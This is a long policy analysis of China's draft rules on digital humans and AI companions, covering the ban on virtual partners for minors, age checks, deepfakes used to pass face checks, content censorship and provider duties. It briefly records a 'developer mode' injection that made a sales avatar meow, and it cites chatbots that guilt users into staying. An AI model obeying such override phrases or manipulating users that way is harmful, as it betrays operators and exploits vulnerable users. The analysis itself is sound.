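The Measures encourage companies to develop childcare services, which seem to include a figure that reads bedtime stories and calms a frightened six-year-old. With a parent's consent, the figure could remember that she is afraid of the dark. If the company presented it as a grandmother who called the girl her granddaughter, the parent's consent would not make it legal. If the company made it a talking rabbit instead, the draft would not cover it, because a rabbit does not look human. The Measures could still apply to the rabbit,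 since they cover AI that imitates a person's character and way of communicating.

Virtual best friends may be the most difficult case. They are neither relatives nor partners, but a teenager can depend on them just as heavily. If the ban doesn't cover them, a company could rename its virtual boyfriend "best friend" and leave the conversations unchanged, but banning them all could deprive a shy child of a harmless companion that talks about football. Regulators could disregard the label and check whether the figure expresses romantic love, demands exclusivity or discourages the child from seeing other people.

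### The argument for a full ban

The argument for banning these relationships rather than just limiting them depends on four claims: that minors become attached to virtual partners and relatives, that the attachment harms them, that companies profit from deepening it, and that milder rules would not prevent enough of the harm.

The best-known Chinese evidence on attachment is a 2025 survey of more than 8,500 minors by the China Youth and Children Research Center. According to Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026), over 60% had used AI, and over 20% said they wanted to talk only to AI. Xinhua does not explain how the centre chose its respondents, or whether the 20% is a share of all respondents or only of those who had used AI. If it is only of those who had used AI, the share of all respondents could be as low as about 12%. The reported figures also cover AI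 in general, so they do not show how many children have a virtual partner or relative.

The children's media organisation Common Sense Media surveyed 1,060 American teenagers aged 13 to 17 for *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (2025). It found that 72% had used an AI companion and 52% used one regularly. About a third of users found the conversations at least as satisfying as those with real friends, but 80% spent more time with real friends. Attachment to AI companions therefore seems common, and much more so than withdrawal from other people.

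The evidence of harm is weaker. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu, Danry and colleagues randomly assigned 981 adults to different types of chatbot conversation for four weeks. People who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. But the researchers did not assign how long people used it, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp, Uğuralp and colleagues found in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2025) that talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as well as talking to a person, and did so repeatedly over a week.

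These results are compatible, because a virtual girlfriend could make a boy feel better every evening and still leave him with fewer friends after a year. Neither study can show whether that happens, because both were short and neither tested minors. Researchers could not ethically give 13-year-olds virtual partners as an experiment, but they could use the ban to compare users just under 18, who have lost their companions, with users just over 18, who have kept them.

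Supporters also cite deaths among minors abroad. Tong Lihua, who heads a legal aid centre for young people in Beijing, said in the Huanqiu report that some had killed themselves after becoming deeply involved with virtual partners. Such cases show how serious the harm might be, but not how common it is or to what extent the chatbot caused it.

The claim about companies has better support. In the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (2026), the researcher Xin Yanyan says chatbots find users' emotional weak points as users confide in them, which can prolong use to the point of addiction. She also cites foreign research in which chatbots made users feel guilty for trying to leave. Companies that profit from attention have little reason to stop this. They have also struggled to keep companions from becoming sexual.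 Sixth Tone's *China Bans AI Romantic Partners, Virtual Relatives for Minors* (2026) reports that the developer MiniMax withdrew its companion app Glow from several app stores in 2023 over pornographic content. Glow's product manager said 80% of its users had suggestive or explicit conversations with their companions. In June 2025, Shanghai's internet regulator summoned the operator of the app Zhumengdao over vulgar content that harmed minors.

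The hardest claim to prove is that milder rules would fail. China introduced time limits, parental controls and the ban on the same day, so nobody knows what the first two would have achieved alone. A ban on sexual content and manipulative farewells might remove much of the danger. The full ban is still a reasonable precaution for younger children, who lose little by not having a virtual spouse, but it is harder to justify for a 17-year-old, who may already be in a real relationship. Dong and Wang object to the Measures' use of a single criterion to identify vulnerable people and would also consider their mental condition. An isolated 19-year-old with depression may well need more protection than a sociable 17-year-old.

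### What companies did in July 2026

Several large companies responded to the Measures by closing their companion features to all users. According to Sixth Tone, Tencent removed the companion service from its chatbot Yuanbao on 30 June. Alibaba and ByteDance shut down the companion services in their chatbots, Qwen and Doubao, on 15 July, when the Measures took effect. ByteDance gave Doubao users three months to move their data to its companion app Maoxiang before permanent deletion on 15 October. Xinhua describes the closures more broadly, as a suspension of the three chatbots' AI agent features.

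The Measures did not require this, because adults may still have virtual partners. Perhaps the companies found it too much trouble to separate adults from minors in a general chatbot. ByteDance's decision to direct users to a specialised app, where it could concentrate its checks, fits that explanation. But companies had already begun tightening controls because of suggestive chats, so the age rules may not have been the only reason.

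Users moved to other apps, some of which began to ask for identification. A reporter tested several of them for Beijing Daily's *"AI陪伴"新规落地，多平台未成年人使用权限进一步收紧* (2026), published a day after the Measures took effect:

| App | Age check for new users | What minors could use |
|---|---|---|
| EVE | Identity check at login | Nothing; adults only |
| MoMood | Declaration of age; adults also enter a name, ID number and emergency contact | Not reported |
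| Xingye | None at first | A small choice of characters, with no login from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m. |
| Maoxiang | None at first | Tutors and other characters on the home page, but none the reporter opened would chat |
| Zhumengdao | None at first | 40 minutes a day and a few characters, depending on age |

Zhumengdao also limited minors to 50 yuan per payment and 200 yuan a month. Users aged 9 to 15 could play a farming simulator or role-play life in the Tang dynasty, but had few other choices.

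The companies had some warning, because the Cybersecurity Association of China had issued voluntary guidelines on generative AI services for minors in October 2025. Alibaba, MiniMax and a Douyin company helped draft them, as did the centre that surveyed the 8,500 minors. Three of the five apps still let a new user start chatting without proving their age.

### Children who lose their companions

Critics of a ban can argue that some children may have no realistic alternative to a virtual relative. For example, a virtual big brother may be the only companion available to a boy whose parents work in a distant city and who has no friends at school. Chen says interactive digital humans can give adolescents emotional support, but he also warns of excessive dependence.

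The usual reply is that the ban removes only certain roles. The boy could still talk to a digital counsellor who listens, remembers his problems and encourages him to approach a teacher. In principle this answers the objection, because he doesn't need the counsellor to pretend to be his brother. The July tests suggest that the ban works less well in practice, because companies can avoid the risk of misjudging what counts as "intimate" by offering minors almost nothing, as EVE and Maoxiang did. A list of permitted services would help, particularly if it covered tutors, storytellers and counsellors that refer children to real people.

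If supporters of the ban are right about how attached children become to virtual companions, losing one suddenly could be very painful. One young user told Beijing Daily that characters the user had talked to for a long time vanished after the app registered the account as a minor's. Companies could offer a short final conversation, explain why the character is leaving and give the child a number to call. This would be consistent with the aim of the ban as long as the child could not extend the conversation.

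### How a provider could know a user's age

To apply the ban, providers need to know which users are under 18. The Measures require them to collect users' ages and take effective steps to identify minors while protecting their privacy, but do not prescribe a method.

The simplest method is to ask users their age, but this stops only children who answer honestly. A provider can instead require a name and national ID number and check that they match an official record. Chinese ID numbers contain the holder's date of birth, but a match doesn't prove that the user is the holder. Beijing Daily reported that young users told each other online that a parent's ID would work and hoped that the apps would not scan their faces. Comparing a live face scan with the ID photograph would stop most of them, unless a parent helped.

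Some providers also infer age from behaviour. Maoxiang showed a warning to a user who had mentioned growing taller and being 170 cm tall, and to the reporter, who claimed to be 13. Both could close the warning and carry on. The industry commentator Zhang Shule suggested looking for accounts used mainly after school and during holidays, then asking the users of doubtful accounts for a face scan.

Such inferences produce many errors even when the software is good. Suppose an app has 100,000 users who are minors and 900,000 who are adults, and its software detects 90% of the minors but wrongly flags 5% of the adults. It will restrict 90,000 minors and 45,000 adults, so a third of the people restricted will be adults, and it will miss 10,000 minors. The appeal channel that the Measures require is therefore essential, but adults who appeal will usually have to provide the identification that the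 software was supposed to make unnecessary.

The ban can still be useful even if it is easy to evade. Zhang compares identity checks to a fence that some children will climb, but that makes getting past slower and more expensive. The children most attached to their companions will probably try hardest, though, and an app that classifies a child as an adult will also switch off the time limits and parental alerts. Face scans for doubtful accounts would reduce this problem but would mean collecting more sensitive data.

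The risk to privacy is a serious objection. To keep children away from virtual partners, an app may have to identify every adult who wants one, and it would then store their names with their most private conversations. A leak of those records could be far more embarrassing than a leak from a shop. Xingye's minors' mode also requires a guardian's name, ID number and telephone number, so even families who follow the rules have to hand over more data.

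A provider could protect privacy better if a trusted body checked the user's identity document once and told the app only that the user is over 18. China is building a system that might support this. IT之家's *国家网信办等十一部门联合公布《分布式数字身份互通互认应用规定》，2027 年 3 月 1 日起施行* (2026) reports on new rules for digital identities based on a blockchain, a shared record that is hard to alter. From 1 March 2027, services that use these identities must collect as little information as possible. They may not link users' identity data in breach of the rules, or reuse records of identity checks to analyse people's behaviour elsewhere. Bodies authorised by the state will run the system, so it may protect users more from companion apps than from the government. It also cannot detect whether a child has borrowed a parent's unlocked phone.

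## Using digital humans to pass identity checks

The draft would forbid using a digital human to "evade facial recognition, voice recognition, or other identity authentication mechanisms", in the translation quoted in Biometric Update's *China's draft rules on AI 'virtual humans' target biometric deepfakes*. For example, a criminal may use a synthetic face to get past an identity check. The draft would also forbid illegally registering or trading online accounts through virtual figures, according to CGTN.

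The ban has two apparent gaps. First, a cloned voice on an ordinary phone call is not a digital human, even if it passes a bank's voice check. The ban's mention of "voice recognition" would apply only when the voice belongs to a visible figure, as on a video call. Second, the draft covers only services to the public, according to Digital Policy Alert, and a thief who shows a synthetic face to a bank's app is not serving the public. The CAC could argue that he is a service user if he made the face with a publicly available tool, but not if he ran the software on his own computer. The final text could close both gaps by forbidding anyone to use a synthetic copy of another person's face or voice to pass an identity check.

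### Why identity checks matter so much in China

Under the Cybersecurity Law, people must give their real identity to get a phone number, post online or use a messaging service. They can show other users a nickname, but the company has to know who they are. Since December 2019, phone companies have also had to scan the faces of people who register new numbers. Many apps then treat the phone number as proof of identity, so someone who registers a number by impersonating another person can open several accounts in that person's name. Banks and government services use face checks to let people approve payments or claim pensions from home.

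People still actively trade accounts despite these rules. For *警惕！你的关注、点赞和收藏正在被交易* (2026), a China News Service reporter posed as a buyer and was quoted 44,500 yuan for a Douyin account with 560,000 followers and about 50,000 yuan for a parenting account with 133,000 followers on Xiaohongshu, a lifestyle app. Sellers advertised one account as having its real-name registration removed. Buyers mainly pay for the followers, but removing the old registration makes an account easier to transfer.

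The police ministry and five other departments put a state identity service into operation under rules that took effect in July 2025. People sign up with a national identity card and a face scan, according to the human rights groups CHRD and ARTICLE 19 (2025). Each user receives a "network number", which the consultation draft of the service's rules defines as a string of letters and digits that corresponds to one person but contains no readable identity information. Apps can use the number to confirm that a user is a real, registered person without learning the user's name.

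China's national online identity authentication service had 40 million users after a year and had carried out 280 million checks, about seven per person, according to *《国家网络身份认证公共服务管理办法》实施一周年* (2026), an article by the police ministry's cybersecurity bureau. The six largest state banks use the service, as do WeChat, Taobao and Douyin. Signing up is voluntary, and fewer than one in 25 of China's internet users have joined. Before the launch, CHRD and ARTICLE 19 warned that the scheme would further restrict free expression and hinder human rights defenders. The police bureau emphasises that platforms no longer obtain users' real identity information. Both points can be true, because the state can still identify users when platforms cannot.

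The November 2026 rules on distributed digital identity, *分布式数字身份互通互认应用规定* (2026), make the blockchain-based identities due in March 2027 voluntary too. The police first confirm a person's identity, through the national service or another channel. The person then holds a private key, a secret number that their device uses to sign requests. A university or public office can issue a digital credential tied to that identity, and the holder can reveal only part of it. The service receiving the credential checks its digital signature and does not need to check the person's face.

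A synthetic face would therefore be little use for a login that relied only on the key. But the police still have to confirm who someone is before they can use the key, and people who lose their keys will presumably have to prove their identity again. The new system could reduce the number of face checks but make the remaining ones more important, because a fraudster who passed one would obtain a credential that many services accept.

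### What a face or voice check tests

RANE's *Deepfake Technology Poses Growing Risk to Biometric Identity Verification* explains that a remote face check usually compares a live scan with an official ID and looks for signs of a live person, typically by asking for certain movements. A voice check can similarly compare the speaker with a stored recording and look for signs that the speech comes from a person rather than a loudspeaker.

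The comparison produces a similarity score, and the system accepts anyone above a chosen threshold. A higher threshold keeps out more impostors but also rejects more genuine customers, whose faces can look different because of age, illness or bad lighting. Suppose a bank sets its threshold so that only one stranger in 100,000 passes. That rate applies to strangers who resemble the customer by chance. The bank can't use it to predict how often a digital human modelled on the customer's face will pass, because the maker of the digital human is trying to produce a high score.

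The test for a live person was designed to catch someone holding up a photograph, which matches the record but cannot respond. A digital human can both look like the customer and move, so a bank has to look for traces of synthesis or rely on other evidence, such as whether the request comes from the customer's usual phone. Customers also cannot change their faces as they would a stolen password.

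### Fooling a machine and fooling a person

Criminals were defeating face checks years before the draft. From 2018, a group later convicted in Quzhou, Zhejiang province, impersonated other people to pass the face check of the payment service Alipay, opened accounts in their names and collected rewards for new users. In 2021, Shanghai prosecutors said suspects had passed a government face check as other people and issued false tax invoices with a face value of about 500 million yuan.

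In April 2023, by contrast, a fraudster deceived a person. Police in Baotou, Inner Mongolia, said he used AI to imitate a businessman's friend on a video call, and the businessman transferred 4.3 million yuan within ten minutes. Police and the bank stopped about 3.4 million of it. The ban on evading authentication would not cover that call, because the businessman relied on recognising his friend rather than on an authentication system. Huang notes that the draft separately forbids using digital humans for telecom fraud.

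The police ministry said in August 2023 that officers had solved 79 cases involving AI face-swapping and arrested 515 suspects. These figures do not show how often a synthetic face passed an automated check, and the technology has improved greatly since then.

Some cases fall between these two types. A bank employee who compares a customer's face with an ID photograph by video is carrying out a formal check, so "other identity authentication mechanisms" should cover it. An accountant who calls her boss by video to confirm a payment is harder to classify. She is verifying his identity, perhaps because company rules require it, but she recognizes his face from memory rather than comparing it with a record. The clearest rule would limit the ban to checks against a record and treat deceiving the accountant as ordinary fraud.

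The difference also matters in criminal law. Fraud normally involves deceiving someone into handing over property, and some Chinese scholars argue that emptying an account through an automated check is theft, because nobody can deceive a machine. The Supreme People's Procuratorate took a different approach in 2008, when it classified using a found bank card at a cash machine as credit card fraud. A ban on evading the check avoids this dispute, because it applies however the person obtained the property, and even if they obtained none.

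### Hard cases

The ban is better read as not covering a security company that a bank hires to test whether synthetic faces can pass its identity check, because the company evades nothing if the bank agreed to the attempt. Read literally, though, the ban would cover the test, and published accounts of the draft rules mention no exemption. A draft cybercrime law, *网络犯罪防治法（征求意见稿）*, which the police ministry published for comment in 2026, offers a model for an express exemption. Its Article 25 would allow security testing with the system operator's permission, provided the testers notified the police five working days beforehand. Commercial testing companies would also have to register with the police. An independent researcher who tried the same test without permission would break the law, even if she only wanted to warn the bank. Requiring permission would protect live accounts, but it could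 also mean that criminals find some weaknesses first.

If a businesswoman has her digital double pass her bank's face check while she is on a plane, the ban should still apply, even though she has stolen nobody's identity. The check is meant to establish that she is present and approves the payment, and the bank cannot tell whether she or a thief is using the double. If she loses nothing and stops when the bank objects, a warning would be enough. The distributed identity rules offer her a more honest alternative, because they let users issue credentials that authorise someone else to handle business for them. The rules also encourage digital identities for AI agents, so her software could eventually log in as her authorised agent without pretending to be her. The ban would still allow her to pass the check in person and then livestream as her avatar.

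A man who has lost his speech to motor neurone disease might talk through a clone of his voice, made from old recordings. The draft does not apply if he phones his bank, but it might if he makes a video call through an avatar that uses the clone. He is not deceiving the bank if he tells it about the clone, but the bank should not accept the synthetic voice as proof of identity, because anyone who copied the software could pass as him. It should offer him a different check, such as a code or a physical security key.

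Existing law partly supports this solution. The CAC's *Measures for the Security Management of Facial Recognition Technology Applications* (2025) require another reasonable and convenient way to verify identity for people who refuse a face scan, but not for those who refuse a voice check. The final rules could extend this right to voice checks and exempt assistive technology when the real account holder uses it openly.

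### What the ban would add to other laws

Most of the conduct the ban targets is already illegal. The lawyer Wang Jun told Legal Daily that people who commit fraud with an AI-made likeness risk criminal as well as civil liability. Since December 2022, the Anti-Telecom and Online Fraud Law has prohibited illegal trading in bank accounts and phone cards. Article 6 of the Deep Synthesis Provisions forbids using synthetic media for activities banned by statutes or administrative regulations. The face recognition measures, by contrast, mainly protect people from companies that scan faces.

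The draft cybercrime law would overlap with the ban even more. Articles 11 and 12 would forbid opening bank, payment and phone accounts with false identities, using someone else's identity details for online services, trading accounts illegally, and evading a platform's checks to register accounts in bulk.

| | Digital human draft | Draft cybercrime law | Crime of fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conduct | Evading identity checks; illegally registering or trading accounts | Using false identities; illegally trading accounts; evasive bulk registration | Taking property by deception |
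| Technology | Digital humans | Any | Any |
| Minimum loss | None | None | 3,000 yuan for telecom fraud |
| Heaviest penalty for an individual | Normally a fine of 100,000 yuan | Fine of ten times the gains, or 200,000 yuan if they are small; 15 days' detention | Life imprisonment |

The ban would therefore add most to existing law in cases where no one has lost money yet. If a man opens 50 accounts with synthetic faces and the police find him before he uses them, prosecutors may struggle to prove fraud. The CAC would only need to show that he evaded the checks. But if the cybercrime law passes in its current form, the police could punish him for using false identities, and more severely than the CAC could.

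The ban seems unlikely to deter someone who is already committing serious fraud. Telecom fraud of 500,000 yuan or more carries a sentence of ten years to life, so the Baotou fraudster already risked far worse than a fine of 100,000 yuan. Some criminals also do not need a synthetic face. *谁在暗中操控我们的"数字身份"？* (Procuratorate Daily, 2026) describes a group that police in Shaoxing uncovered in 2018. The group used 3 billion stolen records, including login data, to control people's existing accounts and sell followers and other promotion. One of its companies took in over 30 million yuan in a year.

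### Why the ban could still matter to providers

The best reply to this objection is that the ban would also apply to companies with a business to lose. According to Ma, providers would have to monitor risks and act against illegal use of their services, including by making suspicious users prove their identity again. Providers can also see patterns that a bank cannot, such as a new customer uploading the faces of 300 strangers in a week. That deserves attention, because most customers model only themselves or a few employees. If the customer runs a legitimate agency for actors, he should be able to produce the separate consent that Article 7 would require from each of them.

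The ban would also make it easier to act against people who sell tools for passing identity checks. Under the Criminal Law, the offence of assisting online crime requires the helper to know that someone is using the help to commit a crime, so a seller can claim not to know what his customers plan to do. An express ban on evading authentication would let the CAC act against a seller based on his advertising, before a customer steals anything.

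Article 42 of the draft cybercrime law would also go further than the digital human draft, requiring AI providers to detect and block criminal use of their services, keep records and report it to the police. Providers that failed to do so could be fined up to 5 million yuan in serious cases. The digital human draft would then have a smaller role, mainly for services that animate figures without AI.

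Freely available models make it increasingly easy for criminals to run digital human software on their own computers, where neither text can make a provider monitor it. In those cases, the bank is the last party able to stop them. Article 16 of the draft cybercrime law would therefore require banks, phone companies and internet services to verify users again when an account shows unusual activity. They would also have to review objections and restore service to people who pass the review. This matters because a thief's synthetic face may score higher on a face check than the real customer's.

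## Political and other prohibited content

The draft would ban everyone from using digital humans to evade identity checks, and the same list of bans covers political speech, obscenity, rumours, fraud and false advertising. A second, milder list covers material that companies and users would have to guard against. Most of these rules already apply to everything on the Chinese internet.

### Bans and duties to prevent

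According to Digital Policy Alert, the draft would prohibit content that endangers national security, incites subversion, promotes terrorism or extremism, or violates "core socialist values", a set of twelve official values that includes patriotism and honesty. It would also prohibit obscenity, gambling, violence and content that infringes other people's rights. A Reuters story on GDN Online also lists content that promotes secession or undermines national unity. Biometric Update includes "historical nihilism", the Communist Party's term for views of the past that contradict the official one. Huang, who cites Articles 11, 12 and 18 for the content rules, also lists false advertising, malicious inducement to buy and telecom fraud.

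The second list contains sexual suggestion, gore, horror, cruelty and incitement to discrimination. Providers and users would have to take measures to prevent such content. In news reports, Li overstated this duty by writing that the draft "prohibits" the material, and Reuters understated it by writing that providers are "advised" to resist it.

A digital human's call for secession is illegal content in itself, whereas a theatre that streams a play with a gory virtual vampire should be able to defend itself by showing that it took sensible precautions, such as an age warning.

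| Content or conduct | Under the draft | In earlier rules |
|---|---|---|
| Endangering national security, subversion, secession | Banned | Yes |
| Terrorism and extremism | Banned | Yes |
| "Historical nihilism" | Banned | Partly, as distortion of the deeds of heroes and martyrs |
| Obscenity, gambling, violence | Banned | Yes |
| Rumours, insults, defamation | Banned | Yes |
| False advertising and fraud | Banned | Yes, in advertising, consumer and criminal law |
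| Evading identity checks with a digital human | Banned | Only in more general terms |
| Sexual suggestion, gore, discriminatory incitement | Providers and users must prevent it | Yes, as a duty to prevent |

The political bans date back to a 2000 State Council regulation, the Measures for Internet Information Services, which forbids content that harms national security, unity, honour or interests. Content rules in force since March 2020 contain both lists and use the same phrase, "prevent and resist", for the second. According to Guo's summary, the Human-like Interaction Measures begin their own list with nearly the same political bans. Someone who used a digital human to call for the end of Party rule would therefore break the law even if the CAC dropped the draft.

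False advertising is already illegal, and a lawyer writing on Mondaq takes the draft's ban on it as a sign that the authorities will treat a virtual salesperson like any other. The draft would still leave it unclear how to treat testimonials from digital humans. *AI医生形象带货卖药 责任谁来担* (2026), an article from the China Women's News website, describes product videos in which digital humans claim to have tried the goods. Under the Advertising Law, an endorser is a person or organisation and may not recommend a product without having used it. An avatar is neither, so it is simplest to treat its testimonial as a false statement by the seller.

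### What "content-oriented management" means

Article 15 would require providers and users to set up what Ma translates as "content-oriented management systems" (内容导向管理制度). The translation loses the sense of 导向, which means guidance or direction and in Chinese media policy usually refers to the guidance of public opinion. The Deep Synthesis Provisions already require services to keep to the "correct" political direction, guidance of opinion and values. The July 2026 draft revision of the general internet rules would require the same of everyone who works for an internet service. A company would therefore have to consider what its digital human encourages people to think, as well as whether it uses a forbidden phrase.

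Huang and Digital Watch say this duty falls on providers and users. Digital Policy Alert says it falls on platforms, which would also have to improve their content review and promptly remove illegal material. The duty may apply to all three groups.

For a recorded clip, the work is familiar. Software scans the script and pictures, a person checks doubtful passages, and the company publishes the clip afterwards. A computer-driven avatar that answers viewers live leaves no time for this, but its operator can still intervene at four points:

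1. Before the stream, the operator can limit the avatar's topics and write fixed answers to likely questions.
2. When a comment arrives, a filter can discard it before the language model receives it.
3. The model's reply exists as text before it becomes speech, so a second filter can check it first.
4. A human moderator can watch the stream a few seconds before the public does and cut it off.

With a human performer in a motion-capture suit, the operator has no written reply to check, so it relies on the judgment of the performer and the moderator.

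Filters also miss things that nobody thought to forbid. In June 2025 an avatar on a Chinese sales stream began to meow after a viewer typed that it was in "developer mode", was now a cat-girl and should meow a hundred times. The same trick could make a poorly protected avatar repeat a political slogan.

Stricter filters reduce this risk but block more harmless speech. Suppose an avatar drafts 10,000 answers a day, ten of which are illegal, and its filter catches 90% of the illegal answers and wrongly blocks 1% of the others. The filter will block nine illegal answers and about 100 lawful ones. Because the operator may face a penalty for the illegal answer the filter missed but none for the lawful answers it blocked, the operator has an incentive to make the filter stricter.

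The draft would also encourage providers to intervene and offer professional help when users show suicidal or self-harming tendencies, according to Reuters. A crude filter that discards every comment containing the word "suicide" would discard pleas for help, so the operator needs a system that sends such comments to a trained person.

### Evidence from Chinese language models

The best evidence of how such rules affect live answers comes from text chatbots, whose providers have had similar duties since 2023. In February 2024, China's cybersecurity standards committee issued a technical document on how to carry out these duties. Companies are to prepare at least 500 questions that a model should refuse and 500 that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first set and no more than 5% of the second. Because the second set includes questions about China's political system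 and history, a company has to train its model to give acceptable answers about politics rather than refuse all political questions.

In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu (2026) put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese models and five American ones. DeepSeek's model refused 36% of the questions and Baidu's Ernie Bot 32%, while the GPT and Llama models refused fewer than 3%. When the Chinese models did answer, they tended to write less and make more errors than the American ones. DeepSeek's answers were inaccurate 22% of the time, compared with at most 10% for any American model.

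The Chinese models refused more often in English too, although uncensored material is plentiful in that language. This suggests that deliberate training explains much of the gap, though some refusals may result from censored training data that contains little about a subject, rather than from government rules.

Refusal rates depend heavily on the questions. Promptfoo, an American company that tests AI systems, reported in *1,156 Questions Censored by DeepSeek* (2025) that DeepSeek's R1 model refused about 85% of 1,360 prompts. Promptfoo had written the prompts to touch sensitive subjects, so the figure is a poor guide to ordinary use. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (2025), in its *Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models*, examined answers rather than refusals and found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese government narratives as the American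 models did. The centre has an obvious national interest in that finding, but the finding agrees with the academic study.

The restrictions operate both in an app and in the training of its model. Zeyi Yang (2025), in the Wired article *Here's How DeepSeek Censorship Actually Works*, compared DeepSeek's own app with copies of the model running elsewhere. The app sometimes began a sensitive answer, then replaced it with a refusal. The other copies did not do this, but they still showed some bias from training.

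These findings should carry over fairly well to digital humans that use the same language models to answer questions. They aren't evidence about figures that recite a script or have a human performer. An avatar can't take back a sentence it has spoken aloud, so its operator has a stronger reason than DeepSeek to block answers in advance. But operators also restrict sales avatars for commercial reasons. An avatar that sells raincoats may refuse to discuss Tibet only because it is limited to discussing raincoats. Researchers could distinguish the two motives by asking an avatar equally irrelevant questions on topics such as Tibet and football, and comparing the refusals. Testing commercial avatars this way would cost little and be more informative than another study of chatbots.

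### Four hard cases

Suppose a comedian makes a labelled digital copy of a county official who falls asleep while promising to work harder. Viewers are unlikely to mistake it for news, and China's constitution gives citizens the right to criticise officials. The official could still complain about the use of his face, and a platform might classify the clip as a rumour or an insult. The rules are clearer for national leaders. A code of conduct for online hosts, which the broadcasting and culture authorities issued in June 2022, forbids using face-swapping to falsify the image of Party and state leaders, and it also covers AI-generated hosts. A "digital human" label would not make the satire legal, even though it would prevent viewers from being deceived.

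**A historical leader in a museum.** Meta-Guide's *The Chinese Communist Party’s Engagement with Digital Human Technology* describes recreations of revolutionary martyrs for patriotic education as the Party's earliest use of the technology. A digital Mao Zedong who recites published speeches carries little legal risk. But if visitors can question him through the museum's app, somebody will ask about the famine that followed the Great Leap Forward. The Party's 1981 resolution on its history criticises Mao's errors, so the avatar need not deny them, but an answer that went much further than the resolution could count as historical nihilism. A historian would object that even an approved answer attributes words to Mao that he never said. The museum could meet both concerns by having a narrator answer questions and letting the avatar speak only documented lines.

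**A foreign politician.** An avatar of a foreign president that announces a fictitious war could cause panic and would probably fall under the ban on rumours. An avatar that accurately translates one of the president's real speeches is a harder case. If the president called Taiwan a country, an accurate translation could break the ban on undermining national unity. The Deep Synthesis Provisions also forbid fake news and require anyone who republishes synthetic news to take it from an approved news source. A hobbyist whose virtual newsreader presented the speech could therefore break the provisions even if every word was true and inoffensive.

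During a livestream sale, a viewer might ask the avatar host what happened in Beijing on 4 June 1989, when the army killed pro-democracy protesters. Many avatars read a question aloud before answering, so the avatar might spread the banned subject even if it then declined to discuss it. Its operator will probably delete the comment, but the filter has to recognise the subject first. Human hosts can also fail to recognise a banned subject. On 3 June 2022, the stream of Li Jiaqi, one of China's most popular salesmen, stopped after he showed an ice-cream cake shaped like a tank. He was off the air for more than three months, and many of his younger viewers did not know why. To avoid a similar accident, an avatar's operator needs a detailed list of censored subjects.

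### Public order or political control?

Chinese officials present the content rules as protection. Du Cuilan, the official at the national emergency response centre, told Li that digital humans are "highly deceptive and realistic" and could spread rumours, incite crime or trick people into buying things. Chen adds that they could manipulate public opinion and that unqualified ones might give medical advice or stock tips. He wants developers to build in real-time review. In the Huanqiu report, Liu Xiaochun, who directs an internet law centre at the University of Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, describes the list as a comprehensive response to harmful content, stolen likenesses and evaded identity checks.

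Foreign reports give more weight to politics. Reuters described the draft as reflecting Beijing's efforts to maintain control as AI advances, and Biometric Update wrote that it also aims to preserve the government's "tight grip" on information. An analysis on the CAC's website, which Reuters quotes, partly supports this view. It calls the governance of digital humans a "strategic scientific problem" that concerns cyberspace security as well as the public interest.

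The bans on fraud, false advertising and dangerous rumours protect viewers, and most countries have something similar. The bans on subversion and historical nihilism do not protect viewers, because without them a fake official who announced a bank's collapse would still be spreading an illegal rumour, and a fake doctor would still be breaking advertising law. Defenders could answer that the state has to protect itself too, for example against a foreign government that runs thousands of avatars posing as Chinese citizens. That danger is real, but a ban on concealing who runs the avatars would address it without forbidding any opinion.

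The authorities also pay special attention to influence itself. According to Duan and colleagues, large-scale virtual hosts and "AI opinion leaders" may need an expert ethics review under separate rules from April 2026, because those rules cover systems that can mobilise public opinion. A popular avatar could therefore need this review even if it had never said anything false.

The political bans already exist, so the draft would mainly change who has to enforce them. Large platforms have employed censors for years. Under Article 15, even a shop that rents an avatar would have to do some of this work. A small shop can't judge what counts as historical nihilism, so it will probably buy the strictest filter available and keep its avatar from discussing public affairs.

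## Monitoring, filing and penalties

The draft relies on providers to notice when a customer uses a digital human illegally. For example, a seller's avatar in a white coat might tell viewers on Tmall that a herbal capsule cures diabetes and that they can stop taking insulin. Under China's Drug Administration Law, an ordinary product passed off as a medicine is a fake medicine, even if its ingredients are harmless. The draft would expect the service provider, in this case the software firm that rents out the avatar, to detect the stream, stop it and keep the evidence.

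### From the first alert to deregistration

Article 15 would require the provider to combine software with human review. Software could flag the words "cures diabetes" in the script, and a reviewer could then check whether the capsule is approved as a medicine. The reviewer is necessary because many lawful streams mention diabetes, such as those selling sugar-free biscuits.

The provider would also have to keep logs. Published accounts of the draft give no minimum period, so the Cybersecurity Law's six-month minimum for network logs would presumably apply. China's online trading rules require platforms to keep recordings of sales livestreams for three years. A recording proves that an avatar promised a cure, but only the provider's logs can show whether the seller typed the promise or the language model generated it. If a patient sues after a year, those logs may be gone. The CAC could solve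 this by requiring providers to keep logs of sales livestreams for three years too.

The provider would have to respond promptly once it discovers the illegal activity. Digital Policy Alert lists the possible measures as "dynamic identity verification", warnings, restrictions on functions and ending the service. Dynamic verification means the seller must prove their identity again, for instance with a new face scan, which could expose someone who had bought or hijacked the account. A restriction might block live streaming but leave the seller's other tools working.

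The tracker's summary does not indicate that the provider must take these steps in order. Requiring that would be a mistake, because viewers would keep buying the capsule while the provider waited for a reply to its warning. The provider should pause the stream before checking the seller's identity.

If the provider finds a "significant risk", it would have to suspend or end the service immediately, deregister the digital human and "eliminate the impact". Published accounts don't define a significant risk. The capsule should qualify, because some people with diabetes can die within days of stopping insulin, but a virtual pharmacist who exaggerates the benefits of a throat sweet probably should not.

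If the seller rented a stock avatar that 300 honest shops also use, deregistering the avatar would end their streams too, so the provider should only have to cancel the seller's use of it. If the seller cloned a real doctor without her consent, the avatar itself would be unlawful and the provider should remove it completely.

The impact of the stream is harder to eliminate, because buyers already have the capsules at home. The software firm can delete clips, but it doesn't know who the buyers are. Its most useful step would be to alert Tmall, which does know and could stop the sales and warn everyone who had ordered.

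A buyer might notice the fraud before the software detects it. Providers would have to offer a convenient way to file complaints, handle them promptly and report the result, according to Digital Policy Alert. But the buyer may not know which company supplied the avatar, since the "digital human" label need not name it. Most complaints will therefore go to Tmall. A link to the provider next to the label would help.

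### Filing and security assessment

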